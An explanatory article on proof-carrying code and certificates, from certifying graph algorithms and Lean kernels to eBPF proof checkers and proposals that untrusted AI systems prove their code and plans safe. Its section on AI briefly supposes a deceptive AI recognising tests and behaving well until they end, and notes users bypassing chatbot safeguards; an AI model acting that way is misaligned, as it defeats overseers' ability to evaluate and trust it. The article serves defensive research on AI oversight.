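# Proof-Carrying Outputs: Requiring AI Systems to Prove Their Code and Plans Safe

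## What a certificate is and what it costs to check one

A proof-carrying output is a program, plan or other answer that comes with a computer-checkable proof that it meets a stated requirement. Researchers have proposed such outputs as a way to use AI systems that nobody trusts. The AI system may write its program by any means, and the people who asked for the program run it only if a small, separate checker accepts the proof. They need not know how the AI system works or what its goals were, but they do need to trust the checker and to have written down the requirement they intended. The idea is older than today's AI systems. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 so that an operating system could safely run programs from untrusted sources, and some solvers for logic problems supply evidence for their answers in much the same way.

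Proof-carrying outputs depend on checking an answer being easier than finding it. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 takes a very long time by hand. Checking that 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 do so takes one multiplication, regardless of whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, which is data that accompanies an answer and lets a simple program confirm it.

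Factors can certify that a number is composite, but not that it is prime. If a search finds no factors, the number may be prime, or the search may have missed them. (Primes do have certificates, but less obvious ones.) Other questions have a simple certificate for either answer. One example is whether the vertices of a graph, which are points joined in some pairs by lines called edges, can each be coloured red or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. If they can, the colouring is the certificate, and the checker looks at each edge in turn. If they can't, the certificate is an odd cycle, a loop with an odd number of edges. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) uses a loop of five vertices to show why an odd cycle rules out such a colouring. If *a* is red, then *b* must be blue, *c* red, *d* blue and *e* red, but *e* is next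 to *a*, so *a* would have to be blue. The checker confirms that the edges are in the graph, that they form a loop and that their number is odd.

One short program can produce either certificate. It colours a starting vertex red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, and records the vertex from which it reached each new one. If an edge has the same colour at both ends, the program traces back from each end until the two paths meet. The paths have an even number of edges in total because the two ends share a colour, so adding that edge completes an odd cycle.

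The *prover* is the person or program that produces the certificate, and nobody has to trust it. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the answer must satisfy, and it is easy to get wrong even for trivial tasks. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of sorting, where checking only that a list is in order is not enough, because the list must also contain the same items as the original. A prover could satisfy the weaker specification with an empty list.

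A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim, and *complete* if every true claim has a certificate that it will accept. For two-colouring, the walk round the loop establishes soundness. Completeness needs a separate theorem, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, but the user of the checker does not need to know it. When the prover is untrusted, a flaw in soundness lets a bad output through, while a flaw in completeness means the user loses some good ones. A rejection is also weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the prover may have found the right answer but made a mistake in the certificate.

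The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for us to rely on an accepted proof. For the colouring question, it includes the checker, the compiler and computer that run it, the argument about odd cycles, and the copy of the graph that the checker reads. McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker keep a private copy of the input, because a program that can alter the graph can pass the check with an answer about a different graph.

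### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate with every answer. The practice owes a good deal to a bug in LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran the project, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The bug was in the implementation, not the algorithm. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a bare "no" was not good enough, and made the program show, inside any graph it rejects, one of two small patterns that no planar graph can contain. From around 1995 they rebuilt the library around this idea, as *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts.

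The checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for LEDA's planarity program and 130 for its checkers. They count 280 lines for the matching program and 26 for its checker. The matching program finds the largest possible set of edges in which no two share a vertex.

Even a short checker can be wrong. For example, four people, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, stand in a row, and each can pair up only with a neighbour. Every possible pair includes *b* or *c*, and neither can be in two pairs at once, so the names *b* and *c* certify that at most two pairs can form. A checker has to confirm that every possible pair includes a listed person, that the answer has as many pairs as the list has names, and that no person appears twice in the answer. Alkassar and colleagues point out that a published version of LEDA's matching checker lacked the last test.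 Without it, a checker would accept the pairs *a*–*b* and *b*–*c*, which use *b* twice. The team rewrote the checker in the programming language C and formally proved that it accepts only correct answers, which is far easier for a few dozen lines than for the matching program itself.

Useful certificates lie between two extremes. At one, a program outputs a complete record of its computation, but showing that the record establishes the answer amounts to proving the program correct. At the other, the program outputs nothing extra and the checker must solve the problem from scratch. McConnell and colleagues admit that finding useful certificates is still something of an art.

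They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor, provided the program accepts every input. The certificate consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and the record of the run. They note the resemblance to proof-carrying code and concede that the construction is impractical, since people turn to certifying algorithms precisely when a correctness proof is out of reach. But it shows that when a problem has no natural certificate like an odd cycle, a formal proof can serve as the certificate for anything a person or machine can prove.

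### How a proof assistant divides the work

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. In the proof assistant Lean, a search process (a person, a program or an AI system) produces a certificate called a *proof term*, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it (Freer and Subramanian 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). Here is a theorem from these notes, lightly renamed.

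```
theorem and_swap (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The letters *p* and *q* stand for any two propositions, and ∧ means "and". Lean treats a proposition as a type, a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. The top line introduces *h*, a proof of "*p* and *q*", and gives the conclusion, "*q* and *p*", after the last colon. The line below is the proof term.

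The kernel works out the type of this term starting with its innermost parts. Since `h` proves "*p* and *q*", `h.right` is a proof of *q* and `h.left` is a proof of *p*. `And.intro` takes two proofs and returns a proof of their conjunction, in the order given, so the whole term has type "*q* and *p*". The kernel checks that this matches the type on the top line and accepts the theorem. If the prover had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, the term would have had type "*p* and *q*", and the kernel would have rejected it.

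For long proofs, most people instead use tactics, which are commands that run a program to build the term. Freer and Subramanian use one line of tactics to prove that encrypting a single bit twice with the same key gives back the original bit. The commands split the problem into the four combinations of message and key, and Lean settles each by computation. Even a long, complicated tactic full of bugs doesn't endanger soundness, because the kernel must still check the term it builds. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, far more than 26 lines, but the same kernel works for every theorem stated in Lean.

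A Lean source file is a program, so building one from an untrusted prover is risky. Building the file runs its tactics, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the machine. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

An *export file* avoids this problem. It contains a complete formal proof as plain data, which a checker can process without running the prover's code. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes the procedure. The checker reads the file's definitions and theorems, making sure that each one's name is not already in use and that its stated type really is a type. For each theorem, it then computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement, as the kernel did with `and_swap`. Finally, it prints the statements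 the user asks for, so that the user can see what the file actually proved.

The program that writes the export file is outside the trusted computing base. The checker rejects the file if this program garbles a proof, but someone has to read the printout to catch a substituted theorem. Because the file is only data, anyone can also check it with a second, unrelated program. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a complete checker for Lean that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can handle all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

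### Four costs

People who call proof checking cheap, or expensive, often have different bills in mind.

Producing the proof is open-ended work that falls to the prover. A true statement may have a proof that no available method can find, and even a known proof can take a lot of groundwork to formalize. Freer and Subramanian describe a formalization of de Finetti's theorem, a result in probability, that took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked the underlying theory.

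Compiling the source means running the tactics and turning their results into proof terms. A single tactic call can set off a search, so even a short source file may be slow to compile. If the prover sends source code, the recipient has to compile it somewhere safe, a step the recipient can skip if the prover sends an export file instead.

Kernel checking is the work that the recipient cannot hand back to the prover. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a results page for a kernel that its developer wrote from scratch in Rust, the kernel checked all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes with 6.3 gigabytes of memory. Freer and Subramanian put Mathlib at 266,437 theorems in March 2026. If the version on the results page was about that size, the check took roughly eight milliseconds per theorem.

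People have to read the statement themselves, because a kernel can confirm that a proof matches a statement but not that the statement expresses what anyone meant. Freer and Subramanian give the example of a Mathlib theorem that the derivative of *x* to the power *p* is *p* times *x* to the power *p* − 1. The theorem has no conditions because Lean's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, and a reader who does not know this will take the theorem to mean more than it does. So the reader has to study the definitions as well as the statement. The length of the proof does not add to this work. For Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, the Lean model has 1,700 lines and the proofs about it have 5,700. Someone who wants to know what Amazon's engineers have proved can skip the proofs, but not the parts of the model that the theorems mention.

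### Three meanings of "cheap"

A check can be efficient in absolute terms, meaning that it fits the time and memory available. Checking all of Mathlib takes thirty-seven minutes, which is fast enough for almost any purpose, but too slow for a computer that has to approve a new plan every second.

Checking a certificate may take much less work than finding the proof, as multiplying takes less work than factoring. McConnell and colleagues report that for matchings the checking time is negligible beside the computing time. For planarity, however, certification multiplied the running time by a factor between two and ten. LEDA's developers accepted the slowdown because they wanted to know that the answer was right. Sometimes producing the certificate is the slow part. A program can decide in time proportional to a graph's size whether the graph stays connected after any two vertices are removed,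 but the best certifying method that McConnell and colleagues knew of in 2010 needed time proportional to the square of the number of vertices.

Checking may also be fast relative to the size of the thing proved. A two-colouring has one entry per vertex, and an odd cycle needs no more vertices than the graph has, so the time to check either grows in step with the graph. There is no such guarantee for formal proofs. The "kiota" kernel took 2.8 minutes to check the Cedar file, about a tenth of a second per line of the model. Some of that time probably went on Lean's core library, which takes the same kernel about a minute alone.

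The three measures can give very different results. A solver's proof that a fairly short formula has no solution may run to terabytes. Checking it can be much less work than finding it was, but still a lot of work by the other two measures. Several colleagues urged McConnell and his co-authors to exclude such cases by definition, by requiring that the size of a certificate and the time needed to check it stay within a polynomial of the input's length. They refused, arguing that the rule would have excluded many hard problems, including optimization problems where certificates had already proved useful.

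## Proof-carrying code, from packet filters to the Linux kernel

A packet filter is a small program that inspects each packet arriving from the network and decides whether some application wants it. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls the machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). But ordinary users write filters, and a filter that accesses the wrong memory address in the kernel can crash the machine or open it to an attacker. The standard solution in the 1990s was to interpret each filter and check every access as it happened, which was slow. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the filter's author send a proof of safety with it, so the kernel could run the machine code directly.

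### The protocol

The *host* is the system that runs the code, and the *producer* is whoever supplies it. Before the producer sends any code, the host's designer publishes a *safety policy*, which contains proof rules, a precondition and a verification-condition generator. The *precondition* lists what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code, such as which register (a storage slot inside the processor) will hold the packet's address. The generator is a program that reads machine code and computes a *verification condition*, a logical formula that, if true, implies that the code obeys the policy.

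The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and the proof together. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it receives and checks that the proof establishes the formula this produces. If it does, the host loads the code and can run it any number of times without further checks. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* emphasises that the hard work happens only once, before delivery.

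The protocol needs no signatures and no trusted third party. If an attacker alters the code in transit, the host will almost always compute a different formula, and the old proof won't match it. If the proof still matches, or the attacker supplies a new valid one, the altered code is safe too. The proof establishes only safety, though, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. Proposals to replace the producer with an AI system share both features.

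Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that is identical to the real one except that it checks every load and store and gets stuck at any the policy forbids. They prove that a program whose verification condition has a proof never gets stuck. The real processor doesn't make these checks, but they would all succeed, so the program behaves the same on both.

### One memory access, from instruction to proof

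Under the packet-filter policy, a filter may read the packet and may read and write a 16-byte scratch area. It may only jump forwards, so it always finishes, and it must not modify certain registers. The host must put the packet's address in register `r1` and its length in `r2`, and the precondition includes these two facts.

```
r2 ≥ 64
for every i: if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i)
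```

Here `rd(a)` means the eight-byte word at address `a` is safe to read. The lower bound of 64 is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet.

Suppose the filter contains the instruction `LDQ r4, 8(r1)`, which loads the word that starts eight bytes into the packet and puts it in `r4`. The generator works backwards from the end of the program, so it already has a formula for the instructions after the load. It adds one requirement to that formula.

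```
VC(load and rest) = rd(r1 + 8) and VC(rest)
```

In `VC(rest)`, it also replaces `r4` with "the contents of memory at `r1 + 8`", because `r4` will hold that value. The verification condition for the whole filter is that the precondition implies the formula for the first instruction, for all register values and memory contents.

The producer now has to prove `rd(r1 + 8)` from the precondition. The offset 8 is at least zero, a multiple of 8, and less than `r2`, since `r2` is at least 64. Putting `i = 8` into the second fact therefore gives `rd(r1 + 8)`, which completes the proof for this load. If the instruction had used an offset of 64, there would be no proof, because a packet of exactly 64 bytes has no word at that offset.

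Some accesses depend on the packet's contents. In a TCP packet, the position of the destination port, the number that identifies the receiving application, depends on the length of the header before it. Necula and Lee's calculation of this position can give anything from 16 to 76 bytes, and a 64-byte packet has no byte 76, so a safe filter must compare the position with `r2` before loading the port. For a conditional branch, the generator produces a formula with one part for each path, and each part assumes the test outcome that leads to that path. The producer can therefore use the fact that the position is less than `r2` when proving that the load is safe. The method removes only redundant checks.

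Additions in these formulas wrap around at 2^64, as they do in the processor. So even the rule that adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing holds only if the original number fits in a register. Such conditions are easy to get wrong.

### Proof sizes, checking times and speed

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time, and ran them on a 175 MHz machine.

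| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and symbol table (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The program that checked them was about five pages of C, and no check needed more than 25 kilobytes of heap memory.

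The team replayed 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Filters for the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the standard interpreter, took about ten times as long per packet as the proof-carrying ones. Filters using software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into the machine code, were much faster than BPF's, but the proof-carrying filters were about 25 percent faster still. They also beat filters written in the safe programming language Modula-3. The proof-carrying TCP filter made up the time spent on its initial check after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about a thousand packets per second, so this would take roughly one second, ten seconds and half a minute, respectively.

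These results are close to a best case. The filters were tiny, experts had tuned them by hand, and none contained a loop.

### Producing the proofs

A theorem prover that Necula and Lee call "admittedly a toy" found the proof for each of the four filters in five to ten seconds. When it got stuck, the programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic. A producer who can't prove that an access is safe can instead add a run-time test, which makes the proof easy but slows the code somewhat. None of the four filters needed such a test.

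Loops were harder because a generator can't follow a loop forever. The producer therefore has to supply a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The verification condition then requires the invariant to hold on entry, to remain true after each pass, and to imply whatever the rest of the program needs. Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant themselves. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs for assembly code.

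Their answer was to get the invariants from a compiler. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that translates a type-safe subset of C into optimized Alpha code. A second program, the certifier, examines the output and returns either a formal proof of type safety or a counterexample that points to a possible violation.

This works because the invariants for type safety are simple. Necula's 1997 paper gives the example of a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant at the top of its loop is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. A compiler has this information because it assigns the registers and tracks the type of every variable. It has no record that the second register holds the sum of the items seen so far, because the source program's types don't express that. Ordinary types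 also don't record which locks a program holds. Necula and Lee had hoped to certify that programs release their locks, and their formalism could express such a policy. But a person would have had to supply the invariants for anything beyond types and memory, so automatic proof-carrying code in practice certified only type and memory safety.

### Cutting the proofs and the trusted base

Proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program. The formula for a branch contains a formula for each path, so ten branches in a row can produce about a thousand copies of whatever follows them. Necula and Lee never encountered this growth in their hand-written examples. Adding an invariant between branches also helps, because it splits a long proof into short ones. Even without exponential growth, a proof several times as large as the code was a burden for anyone sending programs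 over a network.

Necula and Rahul (2001) reduced the proof to a string of bits called an *oracle*. A conventional proof names every rule it uses and much of what the rule applies to. The checker can reconstruct most of this by starting from the formula to prove and listing the rules whose conclusions match. If only one rule matches, the checker applies it and the producer sends nothing. If four match, the producer sends two bits to pick one. The checker then repeats the process for each premise of the chosen rule. A wrong bit can lead the checker to a dead end, where it rejects the proof, but never to a false conclusion, because every step is still a valid use of a rule.

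The rules in Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, show why so few bits are enough. Only one rule concludes that an address is safe to access, and it requires the address to have a pointer type, so the first step of every memory-safety proof needs no oracle bits. Several rules can establish that something is a pointer, so the oracle needs bits to identify which one to use. For assembly programs compiled from Java, Necula and Rahul report oracles that average 12 percent of the size of the code, a thirtyfold reduction from earlier encodings. Those earlier proofs must therefore have been about 3.6 times as large as the code, which is in line with the packet filters of 1996.

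The other weakness was the trusted computing base. The proof checker was five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the verification-condition generator and every proof rule. Necula's chapter puts the number of rules for Java's type system at about 150. If one of them were wrong, a producer could use it to prove that dangerous code was safe, and the checker would accept the proof.

In 2001 Andrew Appel proposed *foundational proof-carrying code*, which removes the typing rules from the trusted base. The host trusts only a general-purpose logic, a description in that logic of what each machine instruction does, the definition of safety, and a small checker. To use the rule that a non-empty list is a pointer to two words, the producer has to define a list in terms of memory contents and prove the rule as a theorem. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a checker for this approach with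 a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. The trusted base is about 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, a proof-producing compiler system for Java, and between 50,000 and 200,000 for Java virtual machines, which run Java programs directly. The foundational approach leaves almost all the work to the producer. Necula defends the Touchstone design by arguing that it requires less work from producers and had already handled very large programs.

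### Why general use did not follow

*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) lists Java among the method's main applications to date, and the idea did not spread much beyond such uses. This is probably because the proofs compilers could write established only type safety, which a host can get more easily in other ways. It can accept code in a language that it type-checks itself, as Java systems do, or code signed by a trusted compiler, which Necula and Lee conceded would probably be faster both to certify and to validate. They objected, correctly, that a signature shows only where code came from, and that people can sign unsafe code as easily as safe code, but most software users seem to have been content with knowing the source. Proof-carrying code had no such alternatives for policies about locks or abstract data, but those policies required someone to write the invariants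 by hand.

Parts of proof-carrying code survived in systems that replace the proof with annotations. A Java virtual machine normally has to work out the type of each variable at the top of a loop by repeating its analysis until the types stop changing. Sun's KVM, a Java virtual machine for small devices, instead requires the code to carry this information, so the verifier only has to confirm it in a single pass. Typed assembly language does the same for machine-level code by attaching types to the registers at each point that the program can jump to. Necula's chapter places both on a scale with foundational proof-carrying code, along which the untrusted code carries more of the evidence and the host does less work.

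### Proofs for the Linux kernel

The packet filter that proof-carrying code outperformed in 1996 has since grown into eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets users load programs into the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. A component called the verifier analyses each program when it is loaded, and Linux compiles those that pass to machine code instead of interpreting them with a check at each access. The verifier has to find its own evidence of safety in limited time, so it approximates and rejects some safe programs.

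*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first write takes up *n* bytes. The second starts at position *n* and may use at most 800 − *n* bytes, so it can't run past the end. The verifier works out that the second write's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't track how they are related. It therefore concludes that the second write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

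The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which won a best-paper award at the SOSP operating-systems conference in 2025, lets the user supply the missing argument. When a check fails, the verifier pauses and generates a formula that is true only if the program takes this path and the access goes out of bounds. If the formula has no solution, the access is safe. The solver cvc5, an ordinary program outside the kernel, searches for a step-by-step proof that no solution exists, called an unsatisfiability proof. If a checker inside the kernel finds every step valid, the verifier continues with the tighter bound.

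For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to show that the second write starts at position *n*. Others rearrange *n* + (800 − *n*) into 800. The rest derive a contradiction, because the formula requires the write to end beyond byte 800, which would make 800 greater than 800.

In a letter proposing BCF to the Linux developers, Hao Sun (2025) reports that BCF accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers have more than 500,000. But a proof can be much larger than the argument it represents. In one of Sun's examples, the solver uses 715 steps and 17 kilobytes to prove that a number that can only be 0 or −134 is never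 −136.

Alexei Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, replied to the proposal with what he called "not a review yet." He pointed out that Sun's public collection held about 1,500 program files, not 512, that many of the failures looked alike, and that the paper gave only three kinds of example. If a few patterns account for most of the 512, the 79 percent figure is evidence that BCF handles those patterns, but weaker evidence that it will handle other programs that fail to load. The figure also covers only programs that the verifier had already rejected, so it isn't an acceptance rate for eBPF programs in general.

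The more serious problem was in the checker, where Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalize it. Some of its rules for rewriting arithmetic were unsound, some steps accepted the user's conclusion without checking it, and other errors let the kernel read or write outside its own buffers. One of the unchecked steps appears in the 33-step proof above. The team showed that an attacker could forge a certificate for a false claim and so get an unsafe program past a safety check, which means Linux would have been safer without the proofs.

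Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. Other proofs show that its C code never misuses memory and that its running time grows no faster than the size of its input. In a test on 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepts, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejects. It also rejected the forgeries and was 1.3 times faster overall. The team still has to trust the C compiler, the program that prints Keel as C, and the eBPF verifier, which generates the formula.

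BCF differs from the 1996 protocol because the kernel does most of the analysis and requests a proof only when it cannot complete the analysis itself. Other projects require more work from the producer. In Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and colleagues also describe, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and packs the proofs into the program file. Wu, Feng and colleagues built VEP, in which programmers annotate their code and a lightweight checker examines the compiled result. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, infer the certificates automatically from types.

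*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a talk proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, comes closest to the original proof-carrying code. The producer sends the loop invariants, and the kernel confirms that each one holds on entry, still holds after a pass through the loop and justifies every memory access. The team's prototype covers only a subset of eBPF, but in early experiments checking did particularly well on larger programs, where the existing verifier spends much of its time exploring paths and loops. Fink regards the safety policy as a central design problem, because it has to cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program may call, and someone has to update it as Linux adds more.

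## The case for demanding proofs from AI systems that nobody trusts

In proof-carrying code, the host doesn't need to know anything about the producer. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the method would therefore work even if the producer were a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most mental work. They reason that no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a false statement, so people can check a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI system that wrote it, meaning whether or not its goals match theirs.

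A more capable AI system is usually harder to supervise because it is better at deceiving its supervisors. But if it can get code accepted only by proving a theorem, greater ability doesn't make it more dangerous, because it can prove more true statements but still no false ones.

Testing can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* contrasts a model's accuracy, which is an average over inputs and guarantees nothing about any particular one, with a sound checker, which protects the user on every input.

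Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim, that only proof would hold up against a hostile superintelligence. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state, there is a proof that none does. If no proof exists, some sequence of steps does lead there, and a capable enough attacker may find it. However, the argument puts no limit on the length of the proof. For a machine with only 100 bits of memory, a proof that went through the states one at a time could have about 10^30 cases, so a useful proof would have to be much shorter.

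Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to find such arguments because they see proving as a search problem. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but checking each one is easy. Metamath, a very simple proof language, has a 300-line Python checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI system could also shorten the search by guessing intermediate steps. If a proof is a string of 40 zeros and ones, there are about a trillion candidates. If the system guesses what the proof should have established by the halfway point, it can look for two 20-digit proofs instead, with only about two million candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro think proofs about programs will divide well this way, because good programmers already split their code into small parts and have an informal reason to believe each part works.

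### Machines that demand proofs

Proofs would achieve little if dangerous machines also ran code without them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build *provably compliant systems*, meaning hardware, software or social arrangements that provably meet formal specifications. Proof-carrying code is the software part. *Provably compliant hardware* is secure hardware that acts only after checking that the conditions in a *provable contract* are met, such as the presence of a valid proof or a cryptographic signature. *Provable meta-contracts* limit how people can create or change these contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

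One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the processors in a data centre would run only programs with a proof of compliance, the DNA synthesizer would make only sequences with a proof of safety, and the drones would fly only with a proof of their own. The group would have to get past all these checks. If someone tried to open one of the machines, its sensors would detect the tampering and it would erase its cryptographic keys.

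Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

They divide the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI systems helping them make it complete. AI systems could do the other three tasks but would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

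The finished program would usually be ordinary code, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and AI systems would turn what the networks had learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this need not make the program slower, because neural networks are valuable for how well they learn rather than how they run. They concede that a network may have to be an AGI before it can write down everything it knows, and that this may be too late. As an alternative, they propose that a second AI system examine the network's internals and extract the algorithm.

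Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more optimistic. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. He points out that cats can't code at all and people can write down a modest part of what they know, which is not much evidence for a trend. In the method he calls *vericoding*, a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the code and the proof. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than make him steer.

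Omohundro has since applied the idea to self-driving cars in a series of forum comments. He lists ways that criminals could misuse hijacked cars, from stealing catalytic converters to blocking roads. He asks for formal models of the cars and their surroundings at several levels, and a proof that the whole system meets overall safety criteria. He thinks how accurate a model must be depends on how strong the adversary is.

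### Where the certificate sits in guaranteed safe AI

Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on biology, so checking the code that approves it isn't enough. Skalse and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, add a description of the world to the proposal. Their *guaranteed safe AI* has three components. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, the *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. For DNA synthesis, the specification would rule out sequences usable for making pathogens or toxins, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The verifier would have to show that a sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

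In Skalse and colleagues' design, the verifier produces the certificate, so it combines the prover and the checker. The certificate can apply to the whole AI system or to a single output, and the verifier doesn't need information about how the AI system works. The certificate may be a formal proof that the specification always holds, or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, Skalse and colleagues also allow estimates of the risk that become exact as the computation continues.

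They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is also short enough for people to read. A formal proof reaches level 9, which they consider sufficient because people need to understand only the checker's few hundred lines of code.

The certificate shows only that the output is safe if the world behaves as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent, however rigorous the proof. They argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

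They also think certificates would help governments or companies that distrust one another, because each could read the specification and check the proof itself, much as countries verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Developers have to repeat their tests for every new AI system, but they could reuse good specifications and proof tools.

The world model is much simpler for some software. One of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification requires that the two programs behave the same way and that the Rust version lack certain kinds of security flaws. The world model only has to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

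### Code that nobody has time to read

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for proofs without assuming that the AI system is hostile. His essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It? (2026)* notes that Google and Microsoft report that AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code. Anthropic used a team of AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux system, but "No one is formally verifying the result." Such a proof is possible in principle. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)* cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that its developers proved correct in 2005 using the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq.

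De Moura also argues that proofs make software easier to assemble. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, because one makes an assumption that the other doesn't satisfy. If each has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct too. For example, a search program that needs a sorted list can rely on a sorting program proven to produce one. The proofs cover only what is in the specification, so the combination could still be too slow if nobody specified its speed.

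AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, describes a project in which AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean in about a week. The proofs run to 32,000 lines, but the main theorem is simply that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). Most people would leave out this size limit when describing the requirement.

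### Proof-carrying output

AI agents also book, buy and send things, and some researchers want them to justify each action. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would distrust agents by default and have software check every plan against formal business rules before anything happens. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI (2026)* proposes that an agent submit each action with a short cryptographic certificate that the recipient can check without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

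*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes *proof-carrying output*, a procedure for decisions that someone may have to defend later. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that takes an input *x* and an output *y* and gives 1 or 0. The rule must be *decidable*, meaning that a computer can always work out which value it gives. The pair (*x*, *y*) is *φ-compliant* exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The inputs are signed documents and answers to multiple-choice questions.

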